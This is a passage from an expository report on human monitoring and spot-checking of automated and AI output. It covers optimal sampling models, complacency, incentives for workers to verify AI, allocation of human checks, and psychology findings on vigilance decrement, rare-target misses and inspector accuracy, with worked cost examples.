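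Suppose a supervisor can check one of two programs each hour. The refund program has a 1 per cent chance of failing in any hour, and a failure costs $1,000. The payments program has a 0.1 per cent chance, and a failure costs $50,000. Each hour without a check adds about $10 of risk for the refund program and about $50 for the payments program. Under Carbonell's rule, the supervisor checks the payments program five hours out of six, although it fails a tenth as often as the refund program.

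Neither rule includes a penalty for looking. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, included one in 1970. *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control* (Moray, 1980), a review of the research, explains Sheridan's reasoning. A reading is most valuable when it is fresh, and it becomes a worse guide to the current state over time, until guessing the long-run average would work just as well. Waiting longer makes readings staler, but it also spreads the penalty for each look over more time. The supervisor should look again when the value of the last reading, minus the penalty for looking per unit of time, is highest.

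The same trade-off can give a claims office a schedule for spot checks. Say that a faulty rule appears in the software r times a day on average and costs D dollars a day until somebody finds it, and that a spot check costs c dollars and always finds it. If the office checks every T days, a fault runs for T/2 days on average before discovery, so the daily cost is

c/T + rDT/2

This is lowest when T = √(2c/(rD)). In the earlier example, a sample of 600 claims cost $1,200 and was 95 per cent likely to reveal a faulty rule that cost $2,500 a day. If such a fault appears once in 100 working days, the office should draw a sample about every ten days, at a total cost of roughly $245 a day. Sampling daily would cost about $1,210 a day, and sampling every 40 days would cost $530 a day. The interval does not need to be exact, because checking twice or half as often as the ideal raises the cost by only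 about a quarter.

Moray extends Sheridan's rule to several instruments by also counting against each look the chance that a second instrument will need attention at the same moment. Longer looks raise that chance. In unpublished eye-movement data from radar operators, Moray and a colleague found that the operators seldom looked at a status board called the "tote". When they did, there was a 69 per cent chance each second that they would still be looking at it a second later, probably because it held a lot of information and was hard to read. A supervisor may misread such a board if they look away too soon, or miss something elsewhere if they finish reading it. A clearer display can therefore improve the monitoring of every other system.

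*Attention when you need* (2025) works out the most efficient way to watch for an event when attention takes effort. The ideal observer either makes brief, decisive checks at regular intervals or watches more closely as evidence builds up, depending mainly on how steeply the effort rises as attention increases. An office could similarly check small samples on a fixed schedule, or start with a light check and add to it when something looks wrong.

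### How people compare with the optimum

People can come close to Senders's rule without knowing it. In the experiment that Moray describes, observers watched four voltmeters whose needles moved randomly at different speeds, and pressed a button whenever a voltage passed a limit. Beginners checked the dials in various patterns, such as clockwise. After several hours of practice, they looked at each dial about as often as the theorem required, and became less aware of where they were looking. Senders also found that the rule predicted pilots' eye movements better than the pilots' own accounts did.

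Hamilton used a closely related task and did not find that people followed the rule. Hamilton suggested that people follow it only when they are working near their limit, and that when they have time to spare they make conscious plans, which tend to be worse.

In *Supervisory sampling and control* (Sheridan and Rouse, 1972), participants predicted a randomly varying signal and chose how long to wait between looks at it. Their score combined a penalty for looking with the squared error of their predictions. They tended to look too often, avoiding long intervals even when those were optimal. Sheridan and Rouse then worked out what each person would have had to believe about the signal for their choices to make sense. This is useful because someone who misjudges how fast a system changes needs different help from someone who dislikes waiting.

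A later experiment by Tulga in 1978 more closely resembled a busy control room. Observers watched several queues of tasks with different values and durations and tried to earn as much as they could. When tasks arrived slowly, the observers took them one by one without planning a schedule, which would have gained them nothing. As the load rose, they concentrated on the busy queues and gave less weight to what was likely to happen next. When the load became too great, they performed worse but reported that the work felt easier. Moray infers that they had lowered their standards. If so, overloaded reviewers may tell a manager that they are coping well when their work is getting worse.

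Moray worries most about rare events. A person who never finds anything on a display may gradually stop looking at it, as an unrewarded habit dies out. This seems at odds with Sheridan and Rouse's result, but their signal was always moving, so the participants learned something new from every look. A reviewer of very accurate software nearly always learns that nothing is wrong. Moray suggests having a computer log which displays the operator has called up and give a reminder about any that have gone unseen for too long, which today's review software could easily do.

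### What counts as complacency

Researchers often call people complacent for missing the failures of a reliable automated system. In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that a missed failure does not prove complacency, because nobody can look at everything all the time and even an ideal supervisor will miss some failures. If the best schedule calls for a look every ten minutes and a failure stays visible for four, a supervisor who follows the schedule perfectly will miss six failures in ten. Moray and Inagaki therefore argued that researchers must first work out the optimal sampling rate, and call people complacent only if they look less often than that. Someone who looks more often is being sceptical, which also has a downside.

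It is safer to define automation complacency as monitoring a system less than an agreed standard requires, and so missing its failures. If an office has never said how often its staff should check the system, it cannot fairly accuse them of checking too little.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies this argument to data from earlier complacency experiments, in which people handled several flight-simulator tasks, one of them automated. The model measures how far each participant's pattern of attention fell short of the best possible pattern. Participants whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored less efficiently overall, but they became more efficient as the experiment went on. If reliability had been making them complacent, they should have become less efficient. This weakens the usual explanation for their poor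 monitoring, although their monitoring was still poor.

In the same model, the best pattern of looking does not depend on how reliable the automation is. This fits a rule like Senders's, since a gauge can move just as fast whether or not the automation behind it often fails. It fits less well with rules that weigh the effort of checking against the harm from missed faults, such as the spot-check formula above, where a fault that appears a quarter as often justifies checking half as often. Whether someone counts as complacent can therefore depend on which model a researcher picks.

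People sometimes look straight at a failure and do not notice it, so counting how often they look also does not fully measure the problem. By Moray and Inagaki's test, such a person would not be complacent, even though the failure gets through. An office that records only whether a reviewer opened each file cannot detect these lapses either, so it also needs to measure the detection rate, for example by planting known errors.

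### Reviewers who choose their own effort

The models so far assume that the supervisor wants whatever the organisation wants. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker with interests of their own. The worker can do each task by hand or give it to an AI, with or without checking the result. They like success and dislike failure, but also dislike effort. Even a perfectly rational worker who knows exactly how accurate the AI is may check much less than the employer would like.

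Two abilities matter in the model. Verification reliability is how many errors the worker catches with a given amount of effort, and execution efficiency is how cheaply the worker can do the task by hand. Let a be the chance that the AI is right and w the chance that the worker is right when working by hand. Success is worth b to the worker, failure costs l, and doing the task by hand costs m. Effort s runs from 0 to 1, catches a share h(s) of the AI's errors and costs v(s). The worker's gain from checking, which Huang and colleagues call the verification surplus, is

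(1 − a) × [(b + l)w − m] × h(s) − v(s)

The AI is wrong with probability 1 − a, and the worker notices the error with probability h(s). The worker then redoes the task at cost m and gets it right with probability w, which turns a loss of l into a gain of b. This is the earlier break-even condition, except that it leaves out false overturns and the worker now chooses the detection rate and bears its cost.

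In the paper's default example, b is 8, l is 6 and w is 75 per cent. A worker with an execution efficiency of 0.5 has a manual cost m of 2.5, so the term in square brackets is 14 × 0.75 − 2.5 = 8. With a verification reliability of 1, the highest in the example, h(s) is 1 − 1/(1 + 2s), so the first bit of effort catches errors at a rate of 2 per unit. That effort is worth 2 × 8 × (1 − a) = 16(1 − a) per unit, and the worker checks only if this is more than 1, the cost of a unit of effort.

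A rational worker checks the AI only if it is right less than 93.75 per cent of the time. The first bit of effort spent checking is worth 5.6 per unit when the AI is right 65 per cent of the time, but only 0.8 when it is right 95 per cent of the time. The last column of the table applies the same calculation to the employer, who gains 14 from success, loses 12 from failure and bears only 30 per cent of the worker's costs.

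| AI is right | Worker's effort | AI errors caught | Final results wrong | Effort the employer would prefer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.68 | 58% | 19.8% | 1 |
| 80% | 0.39 | 44% | 13.4% | 1 |
| 90% | 0.13 | 21% | 8.4% | 1 |
| 95% | 0 | 0% | 5.0% | 0.75 |

The worker does no checking once the AI is right 93.75 per cent of the time, but the employer would want some until the AI was right 99.2 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent, the employer's preferred effort would cut wrong results from 5 to 2.75 per cent. Final results still improve all the way down the table, so an employer who looked only at outcomes might not notice that checking had stopped.

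This worker's effort falls gradually to zero. Other changes in the model are sudden, because the worker gains or loses the same amount on each task handed to the AI and so hands over either all of them or none. For example, suppose a worker has an execution efficiency of 0.8 and the AI is right 65 per cent of the time. If the worker's verification reliability is just below 0.35, they do everything by hand and get about 75 per cent of tasks right. If it is just above 0.35, they give everything to the AI, check with an effort of about 0.75, and get about 74 per cent right.

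A better AI can also make results worse. Suppose the same efficient worker is a very poor checker, with a reliability of 0.05. When the AI is right 65 per cent of the time, the worker does the tasks by hand and gets 75 per cent of them right. If the AI improves to 70 per cent, the saved effort outweighs the extra mistakes for the worker, who then hands over every task without checking the AI's answers. Accuracy falls to 70 per cent.

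If the employer can observe checking, it can pay workers to do it. Huang and colleagues try a reward equal to a fifth of the cost of effort. In the example above, this raises the accuracy at which the worker stops checking only from 93.75 to 95 per cent. To obtain its preferred effort of 0.75 at 95 per cent accuracy, the employer would have to cover about 87 per cent of the cost. It would then pay about 0.65 for extra checking worth about 0.34 to it. A reward of half the cost would pay for itself, but the worker would catch only about a fifth of the errors.

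These numbers are illustrative, and the model has not had a real test. Huang and colleagues fit it to data from one clinician who read 38 chest X-rays both with and without an AI. A case counted as correct only if all 14 findings matched the experts'. The clinician got 17 cases right alone and 15 with the AI, and the AI alone got 14. Using the AI cut the time per case by about a third. By the model's measure, this clinician did better without the AI, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance.

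The assumption that workers know the AI's accuracy is also optimistic. Huang and colleagues show that workers who overestimate this accuracy delegate even more than the basic model predicts.

### Audits that also deter

In these models the error rate is given, and checking can only find errors that already exist. Economists have also studied cases in which the threat of a check changes what people do. In Robert Townsend's 1979 model of "costly state verification", a lender cannot see how much a borrower has earned without paying for an audit. If the lender never audited anyone, every borrower would claim to have earned too little to repay. Under certain conditions, the cheapest arrangement is a fixed repayment, with an audit only if the borrower fails to make it. A borrower who can pay then gains nothing by lying, and the lender avoids the cost of auditing those who pay.

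The lender checks selectively, choosing the reports that a liar would want to make, even if most of them are true. In later models, the lender can audit at random, which can be cheaper still because a good chance of getting caught may be enough to keep borrowers honest.

Suppose a false claim gains a provider G dollars. If an audit exposes it, the provider repays the money and a penalty of F. If the office audits a share q of claims and detects a share h of the false ones it audits, cheating loses money on average when

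q > G/(h(G + F))

With a gain of $100, a penalty of $400 and a detection rate of 80 per cent, the office must audit 25 per cent of claims. If the penalty rises to $900, 12.5 per cent is enough. (A harsher penalty also falls on honest providers whenever an auditor makes a mistake, so the office cannot raise it without limit.)

An office that audited at this rate might find hardly any false claims. Its audits would look wasteful under the break-even rule, but the false claims would come back if the audits stopped. The money recovered is therefore a poor measure of an audit programme's value when the people being checked can change their behaviour in response.

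Software does not become more accurate because somebody may check its output, so deterrence adds nothing to the value of catching a misread digit or a faulty rule. Deterrence does matter for the people around the software, such as claimants who learn what gets through, vendors whose fees depend on accuracy, and the reviewers themselves. A worker who would rationally stop checking at 95 per cent accuracy may carry on if the employer rechecks a random share of approvals and penalises careless ones.

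### Spending a fixed budget of human checks

When an office can make only a limited number of human checks, spreading them evenly is a simple but wasteful way to measure how well an AI does on many different tasks. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) studies a firm that uses an AI to predict, for example, how customers would answer survey questions. The firm buys some real answers to correct the predictions, and wants its final estimates to be as accurate as possible.

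How many human answers a firm needs on a question depends on how much those answers still vary after the firm has made the best use of the AI's predictions. Ye and colleagues call this remaining variance the "rectification difficulty". It is low if people mostly agree or if the AI predicts their differences well. If the firm knew each question's difficulty A, its importance w and the cost c of an answer, it could follow a classical rule devised by the statistician Jerzy Neyman and buy answers in proportion to √(wA/c). A question four times as difficult, but otherwise the same, would get twice as many answers.

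The firm does not know in advance how difficult each question is, so it has to learn this as it spends. After each human answer, the method of Ye and colleagues updates its estimate of that question's difficulty, then buys the next answer where it could reduce the weighted error most per dollar. In making this choice, it adds a margin to the estimated difficulty of questions with few answers. The margin keeps a question that looked easy at the start from dropping out of the schedule for good. Moray feared that human operators would similarly stop checking displays that rarely rewarded them.

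In simulations, the method matched the accuracy of an even split with up to 22.7 per cent fewer human answers. With real data from a survey of 68 questions and over 2,000 people, the reduction was at most 4.5 per cent. The hardest question was ten times as difficult as the easiest, but the ideal number of answers grows with the square root of difficulty, so it differed by a factor of only about three. The method gains more when importance and cost vary as well. An office whose tasks are roughly alike may reasonably decide that an even split is good enough.

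Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing*, study how to decide at the lowest cost whether an error rate is acceptably low or too high. An AI can judge each output cheaply but makes mistakes, while human judgment is expensive and, in their model, always correct. For each output, their method, SCALE, asks the AI, asks a person, or asks the AI first and then a person if the AI's answer makes that worthwhile. It keeps a running total of the evidence and stops when there is enough to decide.

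Suppose an office breaks even at an error rate of 2 per cent and wants to know whether its software's rate is 1 per cent or 5. An output that a person finds to be wrong is five times as likely under the higher rate, and offsets the evidence from about 39 correct ones. Suppose also that an AI judge flags 80 per cent of wrong outputs and 10 per cent of correct ones. A flag alone is weak evidence because it is only about 1.3 times as likely under the higher rate. But a flagged output has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong under the higher rate and 7 per cent under the lower, so it is well worth having a person check it. For unflagged outputs the chances are about 1.2 and 0.2 per cent, so checking one would usually reveal very little about the error rate.

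In simulations that varied the price of human review, SCALE cost up to 36 per cent less than using only people or only the AI, whichever was cheaper. Under stricter limits on mistaken conclusions, it cost up to 39 per cent less. The savings were greatest when human review was moderately expensive. The method used people for nearly everything when review was cheap and relied almost entirely on the AI when review was very expensive.

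Ham and colleagues also cover the more realistic case in which the office does not know how often the AI judge errs. The office then needs a pilot sample that both the AI and a person judge. But they still assume that people are always right. This is a serious assumption, because if reviewers miss a third of the errors, an office could conclude with high statistical confidence that its error rate is lower than it really is.

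Both methods measure error rates or averages rather than finding and correcting each wrong output, so they reduce the effort of sampling but do not replace selective checking.

### Is human checking capacity fixed?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply the idea of limited attention to the whole economy. In their model, computing power and accumulated knowledge reduce the cost of automating a task exponentially. The cost of verifying the result falls much less, because it depends on human time, experience and how long people must wait to see whether something worked. As the gap between these costs widens, so does a "runaway risk zone" of work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Firms will find it profitable to leave this work unchecked.

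They also expect the supply of expert checkers to shrink. Junior employees become experts by doing routine work, and firms are automating that work.

Catalini and colleagues assume this limit on verification rather than measure it. They point out that it fits how AI first spread, through chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can verify in seconds. But the amount of assurance a person can get from an hour of checking is not fixed.

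Sampling is the clearest example, because a random sample of a given size estimates the error rate about as precisely at any volume of decisions. So the share of decisions that need checking falls towards zero as output grows, and the methods of Ye and Ham and their colleagues reduce it further. The assumption therefore looks too pessimistic for measuring how often a system is wrong.

When the aim is to find isolated errors, the number of checks has to grow with output unless the office gets better at picking out the doubtful cases. Even if a new method cut the work by 39 per cent, the workload would return to its old level once output had grown by 64 per cent, which takes less than nine months if output doubles every year.

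Checking capacity could also grow if more people learned to check. MIT Sloan's summary suggests that practising with AI could give people years' worth of work experience in months, which would offset some of the loss of junior jobs, but it gives no data on whether this happens. Catalini and colleagues call for investment in training and in tools that make AI systems easier to observe. In effect, they claim that checking capacity will grow more slowly than AI output if firms are left to themselves, which is easier to defend than the claim that biology sets a fixed limit.

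One argument against having AI verify AI is that the two systems may share blind spots and give false confidence. The size of this danger depends on how often both systems make the same mistakes, which an office can measure on cases with known answers.

More capacity would not help much if checkers had no reason to use it. In the example from Huang and colleagues, the worker has plenty of effort to spare but stops checking an AI that is 95 per cent accurate, and would still stop if the day were twice as long.

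## Experiments on people looking for rare faults

In the model from Huang and colleagues, the worker stops checking because the effort is no longer worthwhile. But people who try their best also miss errors, and psychologists have measured how many since the 1940s. They found that people miss more of what they are looking for the longer they watch and the rarer it is, and both conditions apply to people who review the output of accurate software.

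### The vigilance decrement

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why radar operators missed signals on long watches. Mackworth had people watch a pointer that stepped round a blank dial once a second. Occasionally it jumped twice the usual distance, and the observer had to press a key. This happened 12 times in each half-hour at irregular intervals, or once in every 150 steps. (PsyToolkit, which offers an online version, has raised the share to about one in ten, presumably because few visitors would sit through the original.)

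In the two-hour test, observers caught about 84 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour, then 74, 73 and 72 per cent in the next three, so most of the decline came early. A half-hour break brought people back to their starting level, and a telephone call urging them to try harder did the same for a while.

This fall in detection over time is called the vigilance decrement, and it can also appear as slower detection. In an FAA experiment, 52 people watched a simulated air-traffic display for two hours, with ten signals each half-hour, and took longer to notice the signals as the session went on. A similar delay could mean that a reviewer notices a faulty payment only after it has left, which can be as bad as missing it.

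Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, cite a review of occupational studies in which performance declined within 5 to 15 minutes, among workers as different as soldiers and lifeguards. The effect sizes, measured as partial eta squared, often exceeded 0.70, which they take to mean that time on task explains most of the variation in performance. That conclusion is too strong because partial eta squared leaves out variation that an experiment attributes to other causes, which usually includes stable differences between people when the same people are tested repeatedly. A small decline can therefore produce a very high value if nearly everyone shows it.

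### Lost sensitivity or greater reluctance

An observer who catches fewer signals may have become worse at seeing them, or may want stronger evidence before pressing the key. Signal detection theory separates the two by also counting false alarms. If h is the detection rate and f the rate of false alarms, sensitivity is

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The two people in Wixted's memory test, who differed so much in how readily they said yes, both have a d′ of about 2.

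When observers detect fewer signals, they may have become less able to spot them or only more reluctant to report them. Detection in Mackworth's experiment fell from 84 to 72 per cent, and invented false-alarm rates can illustrate both explanations. If false alarms fell from 5 to 2 per cent, d′ would stay at 2.64, and the observers would only have become more reluctant to report. If false alarms stayed at 5 per cent, d′ would fall from 2.64 to 2.23, which would indicate a loss of ability.

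Raja Parasuraman reported in *Science* in 1979 that sensitivity declined only when observers both had to compare each item with something held in memory and saw the items in quick succession. In other tasks, detection declined because observers' willingness to respond changed. Later researchers disputed how often sensitivity really falls. David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek argued in 2016 that many modern experiments produce almost no false alarms, so the false alarm rate can hardly fall further. Growing reluctance to respond can then look like lost sensitivity in the calculation.

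The remedy depends on why a reviewer misses errors. A claims reviewer who works quickly and compares each case with a rule from memory might do better working more slowly with the rule on screen. In *Visual Inspection Reliability Study*, See (2014) observed inspectors at a US nuclear weapons plant using physical standards for direct comparison, which also removes the memory load. A reviewer who has merely grown reluctant to flag errors needs to know the consequences of a miss and how many errors they are letting through.

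### Boredom, overload or limited resources

Psychologists still disagree about why the decrement happens. In the oldest account, attention is a limited supply that runs down with use. In a second, repetitive work demands too little of people and puts them on autopilot. Sharpe and Tyndall argue in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that the first account does not explain why performance drops so soon or recovers so quickly after a short break, and that the second does not explain declines in complex, engaging work.

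According to a newer account, fatigue weakens people's ability to keep other thoughts out. In another, the opportunity-cost model, the mind keeps comparing the task with other things it could be doing. This resembles Huang and colleagues' model, in which workers weigh effort against reward.

Researchers try to separate these accounts by varying the difficulty of a task. If overload causes the decline, it should be steeper in harder tasks, whereas boredom should do the most damage in easy ones. Mackworth's telephone call is hard to reconcile with the simplest overload account, because encouragement should not restore depleted mental resources. But the inspectors in See's study rated mental demand and effort as the main sources of their workload, which suggests that they were not bored from having too little to do. Still, forcing oneself to attend to something dull may itself be hard work,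 so such ratings cannot show which account is right.

Advice on how long people can keep watch varies about as much as the theories do. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, cites a recommended limit of two hours for continuous inspection. Sharpe and Tyndall cite 45 minutes for operators controlling industrial processes, and marked drops among lifeguards within ten minutes. These jobs differ greatly from one another and from reading claims, where the case stays on the screen until the reviewer decides. An office would learn more by plotting its own detection rate against time since the last break.

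### The prevalence effect

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in 100 did. This tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare is called the prevalence effect. Unlike the vigilance decrement, it depends on how common the targets are and can appear without a long watch.

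Drury and Addison's *An Industrial Study of the Effects of Feedback and Fault Density* (1973) reports a similar effect among inspectors working in a factory, who caught a smaller share of faults when fewer of the incoming items were faulty. They seemed to be trying to keep the share of faulty items leaving their station constant. To keep that share at 1 per cent, inspectors must catch about 80 per cent of the faults when 5 per cent of incoming items are faulty, half when 2 per cent are, and none when 1 per cent are.

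Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, attributed the effect to a change in threshold. When targets were rare, people missed more of them but also raised fewer false alarms, and their sensitivity stayed about the same.

That makes the effect less irrational than it looks. To minimise total losses, a checker should reject an output only if the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one, where

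β = (1 − p)F/(pL)

Here p, F and L are as in the break-even formula. If a false overturn does as much harm as a missed error and half of the outputs are wrong, β is 1, and an ideal checker with a d′ of 2 catches 84 per cent of the errors. If only 1 per cent of the outputs are wrong, β rises to 99 and the same checker catches 10 per cent of the errors.

At a 1 per cent error rate, a checker who kept the first threshold would do far more harm than good. Out of 10,000 outputs, they would miss 16 errors and overturn 1,584 correct decisions. The reluctant checker would miss 90 errors and overturn about five correct decisions, which is only slightly better than having no checker. At an airport, missing a target is much worse than raising a false alarm. If it is 99 times as bad, the best threshold at 1 per cent prevalence is the same as at 50 per cent prevalence when misses and false alarms are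 equally bad, so an observer who becomes more reluctant is making a mistake.

### Failures to replicate, and tests of professionals

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let people take back their previous answer, and the prevalence effect largely went away. They concluded that many misses came from people pressing "no target" out of habit and realising too late. In 2009, Michael Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe used more realistic bags and found that people missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves. An undo button is worth having in review software, but it probably won't remove the problem.

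In a 2003 study, David Gur and colleagues had 14 observers read chest images at prevalences from 2 to 28 per cent and also found no significant effect on accuracy. But their measure combined performance across all possible thresholds, so a change in threshold alone, which is what Wolfe and colleagues found, would not affect it.

People with professional training also miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2013) tested 125 newly trained US airport screeners as part of their final evaluation. The screeners detected a larger share of threats when half the simulated bags contained one than when at most 5 per cent did. They were beginners, though, and knew they were being assessed.

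In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested experienced radiologists in conditions closer to ordinary work. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to a clinic's normal screening workload. Cancer is so rare in screening that its prevalence stayed very low even with these cases added. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the added cancers, compared with 12 per cent when radiologists read the same cases in a laboratory session where half showed cancer. The laboratory session differed in other ways too, such as whether a real patient might be called back unnecessarily, so prevalence may not explain the whole gap.

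People also vary widely around these averages. Ann Speed, a contributor to See and colleagues' paper, describes seven studies with more than 1,000 screeners at ten airports, some using X-ray emulators in noisy checkpoints. Differences between screeners were often much larger than the effects of anything the experimenters varied. No test of eyesight, reasoning or visual search explained more than 4 per cent of the variation in accuracy, so an employer who wants good checkers has to measure how well each person checks.

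### Inserting known targets

Airports test screeners with threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag. Screeners learn that it was a test right after they make their decision. A claims office could plant known errors among real decisions if it removed them before they took effect. If a reviewer's true detection rate is 80 per cent, a test with 100 planted errors would estimate it with a standard error of 4 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish this reviewer from one who catches only half the errors.

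Planting errors also makes errors more common among the decisions reviewers see. An office with a 1 per cent error rate would need to add about 100 wrong decisions to every 1,000 real ones to raise the rate to 10 per cent. If detection then rose from 70 to 84 per cent, as the 2005 figures suggest, reviewers would catch 1.4 more of the 10 real errors. If each missed error costs $500 and each check costs $2, this would save $700 and add $200 in checking costs. If each missed error costs $100, it would save only $140, and the office would lose money.

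Using planted errors to measure detection assumes that reviewers treat planted and real errors alike. Reviewers may learn what the planted ones look like, especially if one manager writes them all in the same style, and get better at finding only those. The measured detection rate would then rise while real errors continued to get through.

Another option is to give people a short burst of searches with many targets and full feedback. In their 2007 experiments, Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways of making people less reluctant to report targets when targets were rare. Most failed, but after such a burst people kept a better threshold during ordinary low-prevalence search. The new airport screeners also did better at low prevalence after a burst than before it, but the researchers did not measure whether the benefit lasted a whole shift.

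Feedback on real work may help most. Twelve weeks into Drury and Addison's factory study, inspectors began getting faster feedback on their performance, and the share of faults they missed fell by half. The inspectors were doing their normal jobs, but the study compared a single group before and after the change, so something else that improved at the same time may have contributed to the drop.

AI aids could help by marking likely targets. Melina Kunar and colleagues (2017) gave people computer prompts while they searched mammograms in which cancer was rare. Correct prompts helped, but people tended to miss cancers the computer had not marked. Based on older research into vigilance, Sharpe and colleagues expect reviewers to disengage further as AI becomes more reliable. They call for direct tests of people who supervise AI-assisted diagnosis. Some of the risk they describe is automation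 complacency, which can occur even when faults are easy to see.

### Do inspectors catch 80 per cent of defects?

Quality managers often say that 100% inspection is 80 per cent effective, and usually credit Joseph Juran, an engineer who wrote about inspectors' errors as early as 1935. RCW asked for the source in *100% Inspection*, a thread on a quality-control forum, but nobody supplied one. One person replied that the number came from a study of highly technical circuit boards and should not be applied to simpler tasks such as checking whether refrigerators are red. Lean Journey's blog post *100% Final Inspection is Not 100% Accurate* also credits Juran, but gives the figure as 87 per cent.

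The blog gives Juran's formula for an inspector's accuracy as the number of true defects the inspector found, divided by that number plus the defects that a second "check inspection" found afterwards. This estimates the detection rate h, but the estimate is too high if the check inspection misses defects. Suppose there are 100 defects and the first inspector finds 80. If the second inspector finds 16 of the remaining 20, the formula gives 80/96, or 83 per cent. If the remaining defects are hard to find and the second inspector finds only five, it gives 80/85, or 94 per cent.

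Better sources exist for a figure near 80 per cent. Judi See, a human factors specialist at Sandia National Laboratories in the US, reviewed inspection research from the 1950s onwards in the laboratories' *Visual inspection* (2012). In a 2014 summary, she reported that error rates of 20 to 30 per cent are common, which puts 80 per cent accuracy at the favourable end. She also reported that inspectors miss defects more often than they reject good items, and that no defect is caught by every inspector. The 20 to 30 per cent range is an old one, which See and colleagues trace to work that Colin Drury and J. G. Fox published in 1975.

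See then ran her own test on thin foil tabs that go into nuclear weapons. *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* reports that 82 inspectors rejected 85 per cent of the defective parts, slightly above the industry average of 80 per cent that she cites. But they also rejected 35 per cent of the good parts. That gives a d′ of only about 1.4, lower than the score of either person in Wixted's memory test.

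Whether it is acceptable to reject a third of good parts depends on the stakes. Ignoring the cost of the inspector's time, the break-even formula shows that inspection pays when more than about 4 per cent of parts are defective, if a missed defect costs ten times as much as a scrapped good part. If a missed defect costs 1,000 times as much, the threshold falls to 0.04 per cent. A weapons plant can reasonably throw away a third of its good tabs, but an insurer that overturned a third of its correct decisions would soon lose its customers.

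Accuracy also varies widely around the average, from about 10 to 90 per cent depending on the type of defect, according to preliminary results from the same study. See and colleagues cite detection of around 50 per cent for liquid penetrant testing, which uses dye to reveal cracks, and a minimum error rate of one in 1,000 for the simplest accept-or-reject tasks. Even experienced radiologists missed 30 per cent of positive images in a 1959 finding cited in a review by the NRC, the US nuclear safety regulator, so years of training do not guarantee 80 per cent. An office that needs a starting guess can reasonably use 80 per cent, but it should measure its own detection rate for each kind of error as soon as it can.

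### How much accuracy costs in time

The inspectors of foil tabs took about a minute per tab. Inspectors who work faster usually miss more defects. Drury's *The effect of speed of working on industrial inspection accuracy* (1973) covers seven studies and reports similar results whatever the product. See and colleagues note that too little time leads to missed defects, but too much leads to false alarms, as inspectors start to find fault with good items.

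Skilled office work shows a similar pattern. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on AI governance, cites evidence from patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

Not every study finds a trade-off between speed and accuracy. Flight Safety Foundation (1996) describes two simulated inspection studies, and Thackray's found no relationship between the two measures. Comparing people can hide the trade-off that each of them faces, because a talented inspector may be both faster and more accurate than a poor one. In *The speed—accuracy trade-off in industry*, Drury explains a similar conflict in factory data. Working faster reduces accuracy within a given set-up, but changing the set-up, such as by improving the lighting, can improve both.

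An office can work out the best pace if it knows how quickly its checkers find things. In a common model of search, the chance of finding a fault within t seconds is 1 − e^(−t/τ), where τ measures how hard the search is. If the checker's time costs w per second, the gain per item is

pL(1 − e^(−t/τ)) − wt

This is greatest when t = τ ln(pL/(wτ)), or at zero if pL is less than wτ. For a checker who costs $30 an hour, with a τ of 20 seconds and errors at $500 each, the best pace looks like this:

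| Error rate | Best time per item | Errors caught | Errors left per 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 68 seconds | 97% | 3.3 |
| 0.1% | 22 seconds | 67% | 3.3 |
| 0.05% | 8 seconds | 33% | 3.3 |
| 0.03% | 0 seconds | 0% | 3.0 |

The last column stays level until checking stops because, at the best pace, the share of items that leave with an error is always wτ/L. Drury and Addison's inspectors detected a smaller share of faults as quality rose, and seemed to hold outgoing quality constant. That is close to what a cost-minimising manager would want, but the level may not have been the right one, since nothing suggests that they worked it out from the cost of a fault. The model also leaves out false alarms, which would shorten the best inspection time further if longer looks produce more of them.

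### What short experiments leave out

These laboratory experiments may exaggerate the problem. Most last an hour or two, and their participants have no job to lose and no colleague to ask. Participants also never get to know a supplier or a program well enough to learn where to look for faults, as an experienced inspector does. Sharpe and colleagues acknowledge that experienced operators can sometimes use such knowledge to offset the vigilance decrement.

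The experiments could also understate the problem. The inspectors in See's study, who had all done the work for at least a year, described their daily jobs as more demanding than the experiment. They also knew that they were taking part in a test. In both studies described by Flight Safety Foundation, which simulated a day shift with two sessions, mistakes and false alarms increased within each session and from the first to the second. A single session would not have shown the increase between sessions. It is even harder to infer from an afternoon with students how reviewers behave in their third year of approving nearly perfect output, or how pay, quotas or the fear of blame affect them.

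### When the system improves

As software gets better, a check becomes less valuable because there are fewer errors to catch and the checker is more likely to miss each one. The miss rates from Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner give a rough idea of how large each effect is. The table uses assumed costs of $2 per check and $500 per error, and leaves out false overturns.

| Error rate | Errors missed | Errors caught per 1,000 checks | Value of a check | Value if 7% were missed throughout | Cost per error caught |
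|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 465 | $232.50 | $232.50 | $4.30 |
| 10% | 16% | 84 | $42.00 | $46.50 | $23.81 |
| 1% | 30% | 7 | $3.50 | $4.65 | $285.71 |

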